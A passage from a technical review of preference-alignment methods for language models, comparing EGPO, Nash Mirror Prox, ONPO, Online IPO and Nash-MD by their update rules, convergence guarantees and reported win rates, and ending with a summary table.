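With κ = 0.1, the target takes about ten updates to catch up. During that time, the model roughly solves one proximal-point problem, using many small steps instead of extragradient's two. Each step needs one batch, and the program keeps every step.

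Tiapkin and colleagues compared this version with EGPO on small preference games with neural-network policies. A variant in which κ shrank during training beat every other method from about 1,000 steps, and they concluded that EGPO's two-step procedure was not enough to stabilise training. This contrasts with the Gemma results above, where EGPO did best.

They then trained another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, without EGPO in the comparison. The new method had a win rate of 64.0 per cent against Nash-MD, 56.1 per cent against an online version of direct preference optimisation (a widely used training method), and 52.9 per cent against Online IPO. It also had a win rate of 53.8 per cent against an otherwise identical method without the moving target. That last result isolates the benefit of the target and is well outside the reported margin of 1.2 percentage points. It supports the proximal-point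 idea, but it isn't evidence for the extragradient step.

### Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, avoid the second batch by reusing old win rates. In each iteration of Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the current model produces pairs of answers and a judge picks the better one. The program trains on these comparisons twice, first to update a base model and then, starting from that base, to produce the model for the next iteration. ONPO is an optimistic method rather than a true look-ahead because the second fit uses the latest win rates as a forecast of the next ones.

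ONPO is designed to find the equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty, so its target model wins at least half the time against every other model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that a mixture of the models from T iterations has a duality gap of order 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent. If the equilibrium is unique, the last model also converges at a geometric rate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, ONPO's relative improvement over the strongest baseline was 21.2 per cent starting from Mistral-Instruct and 9.9 per cent starting from Llama-3-8B.

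These rates explain little about such short training runs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that developers typically use only a few iterations, such as three. At T = 3, their bound on the duality gap is 1.33√D, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting model. Since the duality gap in this game cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.56. For a language model, D is far larger, because the maximum is taken over all policies, including those that always give an answer the starting model would almost never produce.

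The methods differ as follows in the opponent they use and in what they sample:

| Method | Opponent behind each update | Batches of answers per update | True look-ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | The model after a trial step | 2 | Yes |
| Nash Mirror Prox, exact form | The model after a trial step | None (uses exact win rates twice) | Yes |
| Nash Mirror Prox, network version | The current model | 1 | No |
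| ONPO | The latest model, whose win rates also serve as the next forecast | 1 | No, reuses old win rates |
| Online IPO 1 | The current model | 1 | No |
| Nash-MD | A mixture of the current and reference models | 1 | No |
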